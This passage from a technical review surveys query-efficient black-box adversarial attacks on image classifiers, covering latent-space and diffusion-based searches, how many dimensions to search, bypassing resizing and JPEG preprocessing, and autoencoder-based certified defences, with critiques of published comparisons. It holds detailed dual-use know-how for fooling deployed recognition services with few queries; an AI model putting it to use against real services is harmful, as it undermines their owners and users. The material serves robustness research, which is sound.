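| 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

Latent-HSJA starts well and then stalls, and by 20,000 queries the pixel search is ahead on both scores. A likely cause is that the generator makes few faces that are very close to the original and also get the target's label. Reconstruction error cannot be the cause, because Na and colleagues compared each result with the reconstruction G(z_s) instead of the photograph, and used only photographs whose reconstruction kept the same label. They also noticed that codes that were close together did not always produce pictures that looked alike. They suggested searching over codes first and then over pixels.

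Five attacks on Clarifai's celebrity-recognition service, which recognized more than 10,000 people, reached an average SIM of 0.694 with about 20,000 queries each. This was well below the score on the smaller classifier.

### Latent Geometric Chords

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, removed the reconstruction error with a simple change. Their label-only attack, LGC, submits

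x₀ + G(z) − G(z_s)

clipped to valid pixel values. When z equals z_s, the two generated pictures cancel and the photograph is untouched. G is the decoder of an ordinary autoencoder trained on ImageNet photographs, so the method is closer to AutoZOOM than to Latent-HSJA. Both add a decoder's output to the photograph, but LGC first subtracts what the decoder produces for the photograph itself.

LGC searches the latent codes with the method from *CGBA* (curvature-aware geometric black-box attack), which Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023) introduced as an attack in pixel space.

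1. Find a code z_b on the decision boundary by binary search. Every query submits the sum above.
2. In round t, make 30√t small random changes to z_b and use the returned labels to estimate the direction that leads into the misclassified region, as HopSkipJump does.
3. Take the plane that contains this direction and the line from z_s to z_b. Search for a new boundary point along a semicircle in that plane, with the line as its diameter.

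No point on the semicircle is farther from z_s than z_b is, so the change to the code cannot grow from one round to the next. The change to the image can still grow, because the decoder may stretch some directions much more than others. A variant, LGC-H, first tries a point partway along the semicircle and moves back towards z_b until a point fools the classifier. It then searches along a straight line from that point towards z_s. LGC-H copies CGBA-H, which Reza and colleagues designed for the sharply curved boundaries they observed in targeted attacks.

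#### Whether it doubles the search space

The attack by Khine and colleagues searches a set of perturbations with at most k dimensions, although they say that their formula expands the search space from k dimensions to as many as 2k. Their theorem proves that the set of differences G(y) − G(x), over all pairs of codes x and y, has dimension at most 2k. But the attack fixes z_s for a given photograph, so the reachable perturbations are the generator's pictures minus the fixed picture G(z_s). The generator's pictures form a set of dimension at most k, and subtracting a fixed picture shifts this set without changing its dimension.

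Suppose the code is a single number and the decoder traces a curve on a sheet of paper. The differences between all pairs of points on the curve can fill a two-dimensional area, while the differences from one fixed point form only a one-dimensional curve. For a code with k dimensions, the differences between all pairs have at most 2k dimensions. If the decoder is linear, they all lie in the same k-dimensional space.

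The formula therefore helps by cancelling the reconstruction error. When Khine and colleagues omitted the subtraction and submitted G(z) directly, the images were blurred and discoloured. They compared only how the images looked, so this test does not show whether the formula also reduces the number of queries.

#### How well it works

Khine and colleagues tested LGC on 200 image pairs per classifier and reported that its targeted perturbations on ResNet-50 were about one-sixth the size of CGBA's. That margin depends on their own run of CGBA, which performed much worse than the CGBA paper reported. The table gives both papers' median L2 distances for targeted attacks on ImageNet with ResNet-50.

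| Attack | Reported by | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Reza and colleagues | 64.3 | 51.5 | 34.6 | 17.7 |
| HopSkipJump | Khine and colleagues | 60.6 | 48.1 | 34.5 | 18.2 |
| CGBA-H | Reza and colleagues | 56.0 | 36.9 | 21.8 | 9.5 |
| CGBA-H | Khine and colleagues | 74.3 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 50.9 |
| LGC | Khine and colleagues | 64.2 | 40.3 | 22.2 | 11.2 |

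The two papers report nearly the same results for HopSkipJump, so different images or classifiers are unlikely to explain the fivefold gap in their CGBA-H results. If the original figures are right, CGBA-H was slightly ahead of LGC at every budget. CGBA also searches a smaller space, the same low frequencies as QEBA. By this comparison, the trained decoder did not reduce the L2 distance further than fixed low-frequency patterns do. The decoder still did clearly better than HopSkipJump from 2,500 queries on.

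For untargeted attacks on the same classifier, Reza and colleagues reported a median of 6.0 for CGBA after 1,000 queries and 0.9 after 10,000, while LGC reached 4.5 and 1.8. The two papers' HopSkipJump results differ more here, so this comparison is rougher, but Khine and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests on a Vision Transformer. LGC was ahead after 1,000 queries, with 8.9 against CGBA's 10.1, and behind after 10,000, with 2.9 against 1.4. A decoder with a limited range would behave this way, because it offers good directions early but its range may not include the smallest perturbations.

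LGC's perturbations do seem harder to see for their size. In that Vision Transformer test, LGC's final median L2 distance was twice CGBA's, but its average LPIPS was better (0.010 against 0.019) and its SSIM was slightly better (0.996 against 0.993). The autoencoder also worked on unfamiliar data. In targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on the scene dataset Places365, LGC reached a median L2 distance of 9.0 after 10,000 queries, compared with 22.2 for HopSkipJump.

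Khine and colleagues' comparison of LGC with Latent-HSJA is not valid. On a face classifier, they report a similarity above 0.999 for LGC and 0.811 for Latent-HSJA after 10,000 queries. But their Latent-HSJA figures are identical to those Na and colleagues published from a different experiment. Khine and colleagues also label the score "structural similarity", although it was a face-recognition score, and attribute Latent-HSJA's stall near 0.82 to reconstruction error, which the original measurement excluded.

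To start a targeted attack, LGC subtracts the photograph's reconstruction error from a picture of the target class and encodes the result, so that the error cancels when the attack adds it back. If the classifier does not assign the resulting image to the target class, the attacker adjusts the code for up to 50 steps with Adam to minimise a classification loss. Adam needs gradients, and Khine and colleagues do not say which model supplies them. Using the attacked model's gradients would break the rules of a label-only test. They say the adjustment is needed only occasionally.

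### Searching inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, does this in the latent space of an autoencoder, then decodes the final code into a picture. A text prompt steers each denoising step. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) places ordinary score-based attacks between these steps.

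1. Encode the photograph, then run the last 5 of 20 denoising steps backwards. This gives a slightly noisy code from which denoising approximately rebuilds the photograph. Adjust one of the model's text inputs to make the rebuilding more accurate.
2. Run a score-based attack on the noisy code, with at most Q queries. Decode each candidate code and submit the picture. The attack tries to raise the score of whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and may change each value in the code by at most 0.1.
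3. Remove some noise with one denoising step, using a prompt that names the original class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all five denoising steps are done, ending with an attack. Decode the final code.

The attack changes the code in six rounds, so Q = 120 allows up to 720 queries per photograph. A round ends early if the picture fools the classifier, but the next denoising step pulls the picture back towards its original class and may undo the success. The limit of 0.1 applies to each round separately, so the total change to the code can be larger.

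#### Which searches work on the codes

Chen and colleagues adapted six pixel attacks and tested them on 1,000 photographs and eleven classifiers. The classifiers' average accuracy was 89.4% before any attack. The table shows their accuracy after the attacks.

| Attack run on the code | What one query changes | 360 queries | 720 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | all values, at random | 21.3% | 12.1% |
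| NES | all values, at random | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| SignHunter | all values, by a pattern of signs | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Bandit attack | all values, reusing old estimates | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | one square patch | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | one value | 79.6% | 70.8% |

ZOsignSGD resembles NES but compares each altered latent code with the same unaltered one. SimBA changes one value at a time and keeps the change if it helps. For a 224 × 224 image, Stable Diffusion's latent code has 28 × 28 × 4 = 3,136 values, so 120 queries can test less than 4% of the values in a round. ZOO had the same weakness when searching over pixels, and it remains even though the code is 48 times smaller than the image.

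The strongest competitor, APA-GC, left an average accuracy of 17.7%. It is a transfer attack, so it sends no queries to the attacked model. None of the six attacks matched it with 360 queries, but four did better with 720. Several hundred queries to the attacked model unsurprisingly help, so the margin is weak evidence about whether a diffusion model is a good place to search.

The tests suggest that concentrating queries works better than spreading them over many denoising steps. On ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, ZOsignSGD reduced average accuracy to 45.8% with 120 queries in two rounds, but only to 53.9% with 180 queries in six. One update of the code takes about 30 queries, so each of the six rounds allowed only one update.

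Chen and colleagues also tried to make the denoising steps help the attack. One method adds guidance towards the highest-scoring wrong class, which takes one extra query per step. With the strongest guidance tested, accuracy under ZOsignSGD was 6.1% instead of 12.1%, while FID rose from 59.6 to 67.4. This guidance can introduce real features of the other class, so the classifier may be right in some of the added cases counted as errors. The other method searches for a small change to the prompt's numerical form. With 665 queries in total, it reduced accuracy to 15.4%, with an FID of 60.1. Using a similar number of queries on the code alone worked better for ZOsignSGD, although SimBA gained a lot from the prompt search.

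#### Why Latent-HSJA got worse with more queries

Chen and colleagues also tested a version of Latent-HSJA on the diffusion codes, with ResNet-50 as the target. It left the model with 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries and 45.2% after 7,200, whereas ZOsignSGD left it with 10.3% after 720. Latent-HSJA got weaker with more queries because of the file format. It moves each picture as close to the decision boundary as it can, and saving the pictures with 8 bits per colour value then rounds many of them back into the original class. This happens more often as the search gets closer to the boundary.

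Since Latent-HSJA keeps its picture misclassified throughout the search, rounding the picture when saving it probably accounts for most of the classifier's remaining accuracy. QEBA avoids this by rounding every picture before submitting it to the classifier. Latent-HSJA might do much better if it did the same, so this result does not show that label-only attacks are unsuited to diffusion codes. Other boundary attacks may have the same problem if nobody has tested their results after saving.

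#### What the figures can be compared with

The accuracy of 12.1% is not comparable with the success rates of NES or TREMBA under an L∞ limit, because Chen and colleagues did not limit how much pixels could change. The pixel error they measured for ZOsignSGD corresponds to a typical change of about 17 of the 256 levels per colour value, or an L2 distance of about 27. The L∞ limit of 8 levels in the TREMBA tests allows an L2 distance of at most 12.

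Much of that distance is probably reconstruction error. The 720-query SimBA attack barely changed the code and seldom fooled a classifier, yet its pictures still had an L2 distance of about 23 and an average SSIM of only 0.719, compared with 0.685 for ZOsignSGD. If almost all of SimBA's distance is reconstruction error, and ZOsignSGD's own change is roughly perpendicular to that error, then ZOsignSGD added an L2 distance of about 13. Subtracting the reconstruction, as LGC does, might remove most of the distortion. Khine and colleagues name diffusion models as a next step, but neither paper tests the combination.

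FID does not reflect this damage because it compares whole sets of pictures rather than individual ones. The clean photographs score 57.8 against the reference set, so ZOsignSGD's 59.6 is close to the best possible score. By SSIM and LPIPS, the ZOsignSGD pictures are still closer to the originals than those of any transfer attack in the comparison. APA-GC has an LPIPS of 0.220, about twice ZOsignSGD's 0.107.

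Neither the paper nor its supplement tests the six attacks on pixels, so the results don't show whether searching the diffusion codes saves queries. Older results make a large saving doubtful. In Huang and Zhang's tests, untargeted NES on pixels needed an average of 924 queries to fool VGG19 while changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels. After 1,000 queries against ResNet-50, half of the adversarial images from CGBA, which uses only labels, were within an L2 distance of 6 from the originals. The diffusion model's images may look more natural at a given distance, but a fair test would give both searches the same number of queries and judge their images by the same scores.

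### Adversarially trained models

ZOsignSGD on diffusion codes reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained models from 83.2% to 9.6% after 720 queries. APA-GC reduced it to 16.5%. Three of the four are versions of Inception-v3, and their accuracy fell to between 7.0% and 10.1%, compared with 5.3% for the ordinary Inception-v3, so adversarial training made little difference. However, these are older models, trained on perturbations computed in a single gradient step. Such training is meant to resist small pixel changes, not an attack that changes a typical pixel value by 17 levels.

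Khine and colleagues used a more recent defence, an adversarially trained Vision Transformer. The table gives median L2 distances for targeted attacks after 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Space searched | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | all pixels | 23.6 | 64.1 |
| HopSkipJump | all pixels | 9.4 | 36.1 |
| CGBA-H | low frequencies | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| LGC | autoencoder codes | 5.6 | 11.2 |

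The defence made the required change about three to four times as large for the attacks that search all pixels, but only 1.5 to 2 times as large for the two that search a smaller space. Sharma and colleagues had found that defended models remain vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations, and both smaller spaces favour smooth patterns. LGC still produced the smallest changes, but CGBA-H was least affected by the defence, and its patterns need no training.

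## How many dimensions to keep, and what larger images change

Most of the attacks described so far search a space with a fixed number of dimensions, k, chosen in advance. QEBA set k to a sixteenth of the number of values in the image, and several later attacks copied that choice. A smaller k makes each gradient estimate more accurate for the same number of queries, but it captures less of the gradient, and a very small space may contain no adversarial perturbation within the limit. On ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, the best k is roughly 2,000 to 10,000. Starting with a larger image barely changes the best k if the classifier shrinks the image before classifying it.

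### The trade-off in numbers

In QEBA's formula, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is proportional to ρ/√k, so the best k is the one with the largest ρ²/k. The table compares values of k for a 224 × 224 colour image, using values of ρ invented for illustration. The last column is ρ² · d/k, the factor by which the smaller space reduces the queries needed for a given accuracy.

| Grid searched | k | ρ (invented) | ρ²/k, in millionths | Saving in queries |
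|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1.00 | 6.6 | 1 |
| 112 × 112 | 37,632 | 0.80 | 17.0 | 2.6 |
| 56 × 56 | 9,408 | 0.60 | 38.3 | 5.8 |
| 28 × 28 | 2,352 | 0.45 | 86.1 | 13.0 |
| 14 × 14 | 588 | 0.15 | 38.3 | 5.8 |
| 7 × 7 | 147 | 0.04 | 10.9 | 1.6 |

The quantity ρ²/k is the average share of the squared gradient in each dimension kept. Dropping dimensions raises this average as long as the dropped dimensions hold less than the average share. Here the 28 × 28 grid is best, because moving to the next smaller grid discards three quarters of the remaining dimensions but almost nine tenths of the remaining squared gradient.

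The formula holds only while the number of directions B is much smaller than k. However many queries the attacker sends, the cosine cannot exceed ρ. Including the estimate's own useful component in its length gives a version that respects this ceiling:

expected cosine ≈ ρ · √(0.64·B / (0.64·B + k))

With the invented values, the 28 × 28 grid still gives a higher cosine than the 56 × 56 grid at 100 directions (0.073 against 0.049), but a lower one at 20,000 (0.41 against 0.46). Attacks use only a few hundred directions per estimate, but errors partly cancel over many rounds, so a long attack may need a larger space than a short one.

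Choosing a space by ρ²/k alone can leave an attacker with no usable perturbation for some images. In the noise test by Guo and colleagues, the best space had 2,352 values, which suggests that ρ/√k peaks there. Their Carlini-Wagner results, by the same rough method as before, give a ρ² of about 0.40 with 2,352 values and 0.17 with 588, so ρ²/k is instead about 1.7 times larger in the smaller space. But the attack failed on 4.5% of images in that smaller space, even though it could compute the gradient.

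Guo and colleagues' label-only attack sets how many frequencies to keep for each image. It starts several runs, each keeping a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth or a thirty-second of the frequencies along each side, and repeatedly drops the less successful half of the runs. This adapts to images that are vulnerable at different frequencies, but it uses queries on runs it later drops.

### What happens when only k changes

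Two papers varied k and kept the rest of the attack the same. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) ran targeted QEBA attacks with resized noise on a ResNet-18 classifier, using 1,000 images and 5,000 queries per image.

*GSBA^K* addresses a harder task, in which the attacker must replace the classifier's K highest-scoring classes with K chosen ones. The attack first estimates a gradient at the original photograph and follows it until the chosen classes have the highest scores. It then moves along the boundary in semicircles, as CGBA does. It gives more weight to random directions that raise the scores of more of the chosen classes, and by larger amounts. It draws all these directions from the lowest frequencies, normally the lowest quarter along each side of the image. The paper tested other fractions on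 ResNet-50 with K = 2 and 100 images.

| Reduction per side | k | QEBA, mean L2 distance | GSBA^K, median after 4,000 queries | GSBA^K, median after 8,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 29.7 | 15.82 | 10.30 |
| 2 | 37,632 | 21.9 | 12.55 | 8.47 |
| 3 | about 16,700 | – | 11.74 | 7.05 |
| 4 | 9,408 | 19.4 | 9.29 | 5.72 |
| 6 | about 4,200 | – | 11.72 | 6.40 |
| 8 | 2,352 | 19.9 | 10.22 | 6.92 |
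| 16 | 588 | 26.3 | – | – |
| 32 | 147 | 42.9 | – | – |

Reducing each side by a factor of four worked best in every column, but results changed fairly little near that factor. QEBA did almost as well with 2,352 values as with 9,408. The dip at a factor of four in the GSBA^K results may partly be chance, since going from six to eight helped at one budget and hurt at the other. An attacker can therefore miss the best k by a factor of four and lose little. But a much smaller space does serious harm. With 147 values, QEBA did worse than with no reduction.

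The low-frequency space is only part of GSBA^K's advantage over other attacks. With 10,000 queries and an L2 limit of 4, it succeeded in 71.6% of targeted attacks with K = 1, compared with 35.5% for the Square Attack. With K = 4, the rates were 15.0% and 3.1%. Its starting point and its search along the boundary also affect these results, so the table above is better evidence about the effect of k.

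### PSBA, which grows the projection

Zhang and colleagues included the choice of k in their progressive-scale boundary attack (PSBA). PSBA uses the same loop as HopSkipJump and QEBA, but takes its directions from a trained generator whose output grows in stages.

1. Compute gradients on surrogate models, as for NonLinear-BA.
2. Train a GAN to produce 7 × 7 versions of these gradients. Then add layers that double the output to 14 × 14, 28 × 28 and so on, up to 224 × 224, and train again at each size.
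3. Starting with the 7 × 7 generator, attack ten pairs of images for ten rounds, with 100 directions per round. Interpolation enlarges each output to the full image size.
4. Try the next size and keep going as long as the average distance does not get worse. At the first worse result, return to the previous size and use it for every later attack.

The code always has 9,408 values, so the enlargement changes only the size of the patterns. At 28 × 28 in three colours, the generator's output has 2,352 values, and the enlarged patterns cannot span more dimensions than that. Choosing this size means testing four sizes on ten pairs with more than 1,000 queries per test, or over 40,000 queries to the attacked model in total. The published success rates do not include these queries, which are a small addition for an attacker with thousands of images but prohibitive for an attacker with only one.

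#### What the theory shows

Zhang and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the cosine. If the decoder is linear and stretches all directions equally, and the classifier is linear too, it becomes approximately

cosine ≥ ρ · [1 − k² · ln(k/p) / (4B)]

where p is the probability that the bound fails. A larger k raises ρ, which cannot exceed 1, while the penalty grows without limit, so they conclude that the best k is neither tiny nor very large.

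The bound is far too loose to locate that k. For 2,352 values, 100 directions and p = 0.05, the penalty is about 149,000, so the bound guarantees nothing. It becomes positive only when each estimate uses nearly 15 million directions or more. QEBA's formula gives realistic numbers for the same trade-off. PSBA's search stops at the first worse result, so it also relies on performance rising to a single peak and then falling. Zhang and colleagues left open when that is true.

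Their analysis does show how a learned projection can beat a fixed one of the same size. QEBA's projections treat all directions in the smaller space alike, but a generator can stretch some more than others. If it stretches the true gradient's direction most, its random outputs will tend to align more closely with the gradient. Zhang and colleagues measured the 28 × 28 generator's outputs and found, on all four of their datasets, a clearly larger component along the gradient than along an average perpendicular direction.

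#### Results by dataset and classifier

The table gives success rates for 50 image pairs. QEBA used resized noise on a 56 × 56 grid. The thresholds range from a mean squared difference of 0.0001 on CelebA to 0.01 on ImageNet. The ImageNet threshold corresponds to about 25 of the 256 levels per colour value.

| Dataset | Classifier | HopSkipJump, 2,000 queries | QEBA, 2,000 | PSBA, 2,000 | QEBA, 10,000 | PSBA, 10,000 |
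|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 2% | 60% | 78% | 100% | 98% |
| MNIST | ResNeXt-50 | 4% | 76% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 26% | 82% | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt-50 | 32% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 20% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| CelebA | ResNeXt-50 | 24% | 60% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 24% | 54% | 54% | 100% | 98% |
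| ImageNet | ResNeXt-50 | 20% | 40% | 42% | 96% | 98% |

PSBA's lead is largest on faces and digits, and early in the attack. After 1,000 queries, it had succeeded on 86% of the CelebA pairs with ResNet-18, against 48% for QEBA. By 10,000 queries, QEBA had caught up or moved slightly ahead in most comparisons, which would happen if PSBA's smaller space limited how well it could eventually do. On ImageNet, the two performed about the same at both budgets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's thousand classes make the decision boundary too irregular for this kind of attack to improve much.

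Another possible reason is that QEBA already uses the best size for most ImageNet classifiers, so the search could not improve on it. Zhang and colleagues repeated the search on nine classifiers per dataset. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, 28 × 28 was best for eight of the nine, and on MNIST for seven. On ImageNet it was best only for ResNet-18. The other eight did best with 56 × 56, which QEBA uses without any search.

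Zhang and colleagues enlarged MNIST's 28 × 28 digits to 224 × 224 pixels before attacking, as they did with the 32 × 32 pictures of CIFAR-10. Choosing a 28 × 28 grid for the digits merely undoes this enlargement, which explains the MNIST result. The ImageNet and CelebA results are better evidence of how much a classifier's input can shrink.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of the space's size separately from the effect of training. The full-size generator was among the worst they tried. When they kept only the lowest frequencies of its output, without retraining it, the attack improved greatly, and on MNIST it beat every competing method. The generator had learned useful patterns, but they helped only after the attacker removed the fine detail.

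### Large files that the classifier shrinks

A photograph of 1920 × 1080 pixels has 6,220,800 colour values. Suppose a service reduces it to 224 × 224 before classifying it. Ordinary resizing computes each value of the small image as a weighted average of values in the large one, so it amounts to multiplying the file x by a fixed table of weights M. If ∇ is the classifier's gradient for the small image, the gradient for the file is

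Mᵀ∇

The gradient with respect to the full-size image always lies in a space of 150,528 dimensions, one for each value of the small image. The other 97.6% of directions in the file have no effect on the model's output. An attacker who knows the resizing rule can use it as a projection with ρ = 1 and d/k = 41, without training anything. Adding QEBA's 56 × 56 grid raises d/k to 661. If that grid captures half of the small image's gradient, the formula gives a saving of about 165-fold.

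The resizing method determines how many of the photograph's pixels can affect the classifier's output. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one pixel for each pixel of the small image, so it uses 2.4% of the photograph's pixels. Plain bilinear resizing averages four pixels for each pixel of the small image, so it uses at most 9.7%. Methods that blur the photograph first use every pixel, but the output still depends on only 150,528 averages.

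#### What ignoring the resizing costs

Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much worse attacks perform when they ignore a service's preprocessing. Their bypassing attack shrinks the photograph, attacks the small image, and then computes the smallest change to the large photograph that makes it shrink to the attacked image. For resizing, this last step has an exact solution and needs no queries. The table gives mean L2 distances, measured on the original file, after 5,000 queries with the best settings found for each attack.

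| Step before the classifier | HopSkipJump, untargeted: unaware | Bypassing | QEBA, targeted: unaware | Bypassing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 19.1 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 | 90.5 | 19.4 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 | 90.3 | 30.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a sevenfold increase in distance, comes from HopSkipJump's default settings. With tuned settings, nearest-neighbour resizing makes the distance about 4.5 times as large.

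That factor is almost exactly the ratio of the image sides, 1,024/224 = 4.6. For 512-pixel files the ratio is 2.3, and the unaware distances were again about 2.3 times as large. This happens because an unaware attack changes all the pixels of the 1,024-pixel file about equally, although the classifier uses only one in 21. Changing the other 20 raises the L2 distance by a factor of √21, or 4.6. In the untargeted HopSkipJump attacks, the typical change per colour value was about 2.4 of the 256 levels on both the 1,024-pixel file and the bare classifier. The unaware attack therefore changed the pixels the classifier uses just as little, with the same number of queries. An attacker who learned about the resizing afterwards could restore the ignored pixels to their original values.

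This qualifies the factor of 41 in the example. Noise in directions that the classifier ignores makes the estimated gradient look much worse without affecting the classifier's output, but it still matters because it counts toward an L2 limit. The gap also persisted at every budget from 500 to 50,000 queries, so an unaware attacker cannot close it by sending more queries.

Bilinear resizing harms unaware full-space attacks more than nearest-neighbour resizing does, because averaging neighbouring pixels partly cancels their independent noise. HopSkipJump's targeted distance rose from 153 with nearest-neighbour resizing to 188 with bilinear, while QEBA's stayed at 90 because smooth noise survives averaging. Unaware QEBA worked best with a 32 × 32 grid (3,072 values) for files 256, 512 and 1,024 pixels across, although this was the coarsest grid tested for the largest files. The right number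 of dimensions appears to depend on the resized input to the classifier and hardly at all on the size of the file.

#### What the attacker can regain

The attacker first has to identify the resizing rule. Sitawarin and colleagues do this with two images that differ by one level in one pixel but get different labels. Finding such a pair takes about 40 queries. The attacker then guesses a rule and alters both images in ways that would not affect their labels if the guess were right. If a label changes, the guess was wrong. On models hosted by Hugging Face, this took about 49 queries on average when the attacker considered only common sizes, and 632 when any size from 200 to 800 pixels was possible. The attacker only has to identify the rule once per service.

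Rounding and JPEG compression are harder to bypass, because the attacker cannot choose freely among the images they produce. Sitawarin and colleagues apply the known rounding or compression to each random direction before using it, so that the queries concentrate on changes that survive. With JPEG compression at quality 60, this reduced QEBA's distance from 52.7 to 21.0.

The attacker gains less from modelling realistic combinations of preprocessing steps. When the service shrank a 1,024-pixel file to 256 pixels, cropped it to 224 and rounded it to 8 bits, modelling all three steps reduced QEBA's distance only from 122.4 to 97.9. Image files normally store 8-bit values, so this test is closer to real use than resizing alone. Bypassing can make the attack worse when the file is only slightly too large. For 256-pixel files and bilinear resizing, it increased HopSkipJump's untargeted distance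 from 5.1 to 6.1, because the smallest change to the small image no longer corresponds to the smallest change to the file. The method designed for rounding and JPEG reached 3.4 in the same test.

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, had already designed a label-only attack that accounts for the scaling step when it samples directions. They found that most defences meant to protect that step fail against it. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this attack on 1,024-pixel files with nearest-neighbour resizing. It nearly matched bypassing for untargeted HopSkipJump (3.9 against 3.7) but did clearly worse for targeted QEBA (32.2 against 19.4).

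### Models that read fine detail

Some models process large images at full resolution, either in tiles or whole. Most of the image's pixel values can then affect the output, so resizing no longer provides a projection that keeps the whole gradient.

A grid that works well for a shrunken photograph may be too coarse for a 1920 × 1080 image. Each cell of a 56 × 56 grid stretched over that image covers about 34 × 19 pixels, which is larger than a letter of small print. A 224 × 224 tile would contain only about 230 adjustable values. In the QEBA tests on 224 × 224 images, 588 values were too few, and 147 were worse than no reduction. Giving every tile a grid as fine as QEBA's would take about 389,000 values in total, more than the entire input of a 224 × 224 classifier.

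The attacker may not need to change every tile. If the model's answer depends on one line of text or one small object, a 56 × 56 grid over that tile brings k back to 9,408. This works only if the attacker can find the tile and if information from the other tiles does not outweigh the change. These estimates are extrapolated from classifiers with 224 × 224 pixel inputs, and tiled models may respond differently.

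Convolutional decoders avoid the coarse grid because their codes grow with the image. Stable Diffusion's code has 3,136 values for a 224 × 224 image but 129,600 for a 1920 × 1080 one. The larger code keeps the fine detail but makes the search much larger. It would be a poor choice against a service that shrinks its input, since the attacker would be searching almost as many values as the classifier receives. It would be better to decode at 224 × 224 and then enlarge the change to fit the file.

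### Tight L∞ limits

An L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing pixels that resizing ignores doesn't reduce the change allowed in the others. With nearest-neighbour resizing, an attacker who doesn't know about the resizing should therefore be able to attack the large file directly without the 4.6-fold penalty seen in the L2 tests. Resizing by averaging still weakens independent noise under an L∞ limit, so smooth directions remain useful in that case.

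However, the limit also makes a small space more restrictive. AutoZOOM's poor results under tight L∞ limits showed that using a decoder is risky if it cannot reproduce the gradient's sign from pixel to pixel. Zhang and colleagues compared PSBA with RayS, a label-only attack designed for L∞ limits. RayS tries the signs of the perturbation in large blocks and then smaller ones, so it starts with few dimensions but is not confined to them. They allowed each attack up to 10,000 queries per image on a ResNet-18 ImageNet classifier.

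For untargeted attacks with a limit of 0.05, or 13 of the 256 levels, RayS succeeded on all 100 images with a mean of 529 queries, PSBA on 99 with 597, and HopSkipJump on 88 with 1,783. PSBA's result is good for a fixed space of smooth patterns, since its generator was designed for L2 distances. For targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues report that no method was effective at 0.05. With a limit of 0.30, which allows clearly visible changes of up to 77 levels, PSBA succeeded on 96% of images, HopSkipJump on 45%, and RayS on 2%. RayS's designers had not described a targeted version, so Zhang and colleagues had to improvise one.

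An attacker facing a tight limit could start with a coarse grid and refine it once progress stops. ZOO did this in 2017 on an image of a bagel, enlarging the grid in stages, whereas PSBA uses one preselected size throughout the attack.

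## Autoencoders on the defender's side

Defenders use the same networks as attackers, for two purposes. The first is to reduce the number of dimensions, which causes defenders the same problem as attackers when they can't see inside a model and have to train a protective network in front of it by sending queries. The protective network can guarantee safety against every perturbation below a certain size, but training it can take billions of queries. The second is to remove perturbations by passing every incoming image through an autoencoder or image generator. The best-known defences of this kind failed once attackers took them into account.

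### Protecting a model by queries alone

In *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) considered a model whose owner will not share its weights, for instance because they could reveal private training data. Their method, zeroth-order autoencoder-based denoised smoothing (ZO-AE-DS), uses AutoZOOM's idea of estimating gradients through a decoder.

#### What a certified radius means

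ZO-AE-DS builds on randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer. A small perturbation hardly changes the range of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote by much. If the winning class gets a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up a share p₂, the answer stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

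R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. R is the certified radius, which is 0.32 when σ = 0.25 and the shares are 90% and 10%. In practice the defender estimates the shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

Certified accuracy at radius r is the percentage of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius above r. At r = 0 it is ordinary accuracy. The radii are small. On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.25 (or 64/255) is equivalent to changing every colour value by about one of its 256 levels.

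Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images. Denoised smoothing therefore puts a denoiser N in front of the classifier f and trains it to minimise

‖N(x + δ) − x‖² + γ · CE(f(N(x + δ)), f(x))

where δ is the noise, γ is a weight, and CE, the cross-entropy, measures how much two predictions disagree. The defender can compute the left-hand term without the classifier. To reduce the right-hand term, the defender has to know how the classifier responds to changes in the denoised image.

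#### Why the direct version fails

The defender can differentiate the denoiser exactly, but has to estimate the classifier's gradient with respect to each of the d values in the denoised image. This is the same problem the attacker faces, and the defender has to solve it for every training image at every step.

Zhang and colleagues first trained a denoiser directly on CIFAR-10, estimating each gradient from 192 random directions. With d = 3,072, the error formula for averaged random directions implies a cosine of about 0.24 between the estimated and true gradients. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 5.06%, compared with 30.22% for a denoiser trained with true gradients. Ordinary accuracy was also lower, at 44.81% compared with 71.80%.

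Attackers often succeed with much worse estimates, but a defender has to train a whole network that works on images it has never seen.

#### Moving the estimate into a small space

ZO-AE-DS places an autoencoder between the denoiser and the classifier.

1. Train the autoencoder to rebuild clean images.
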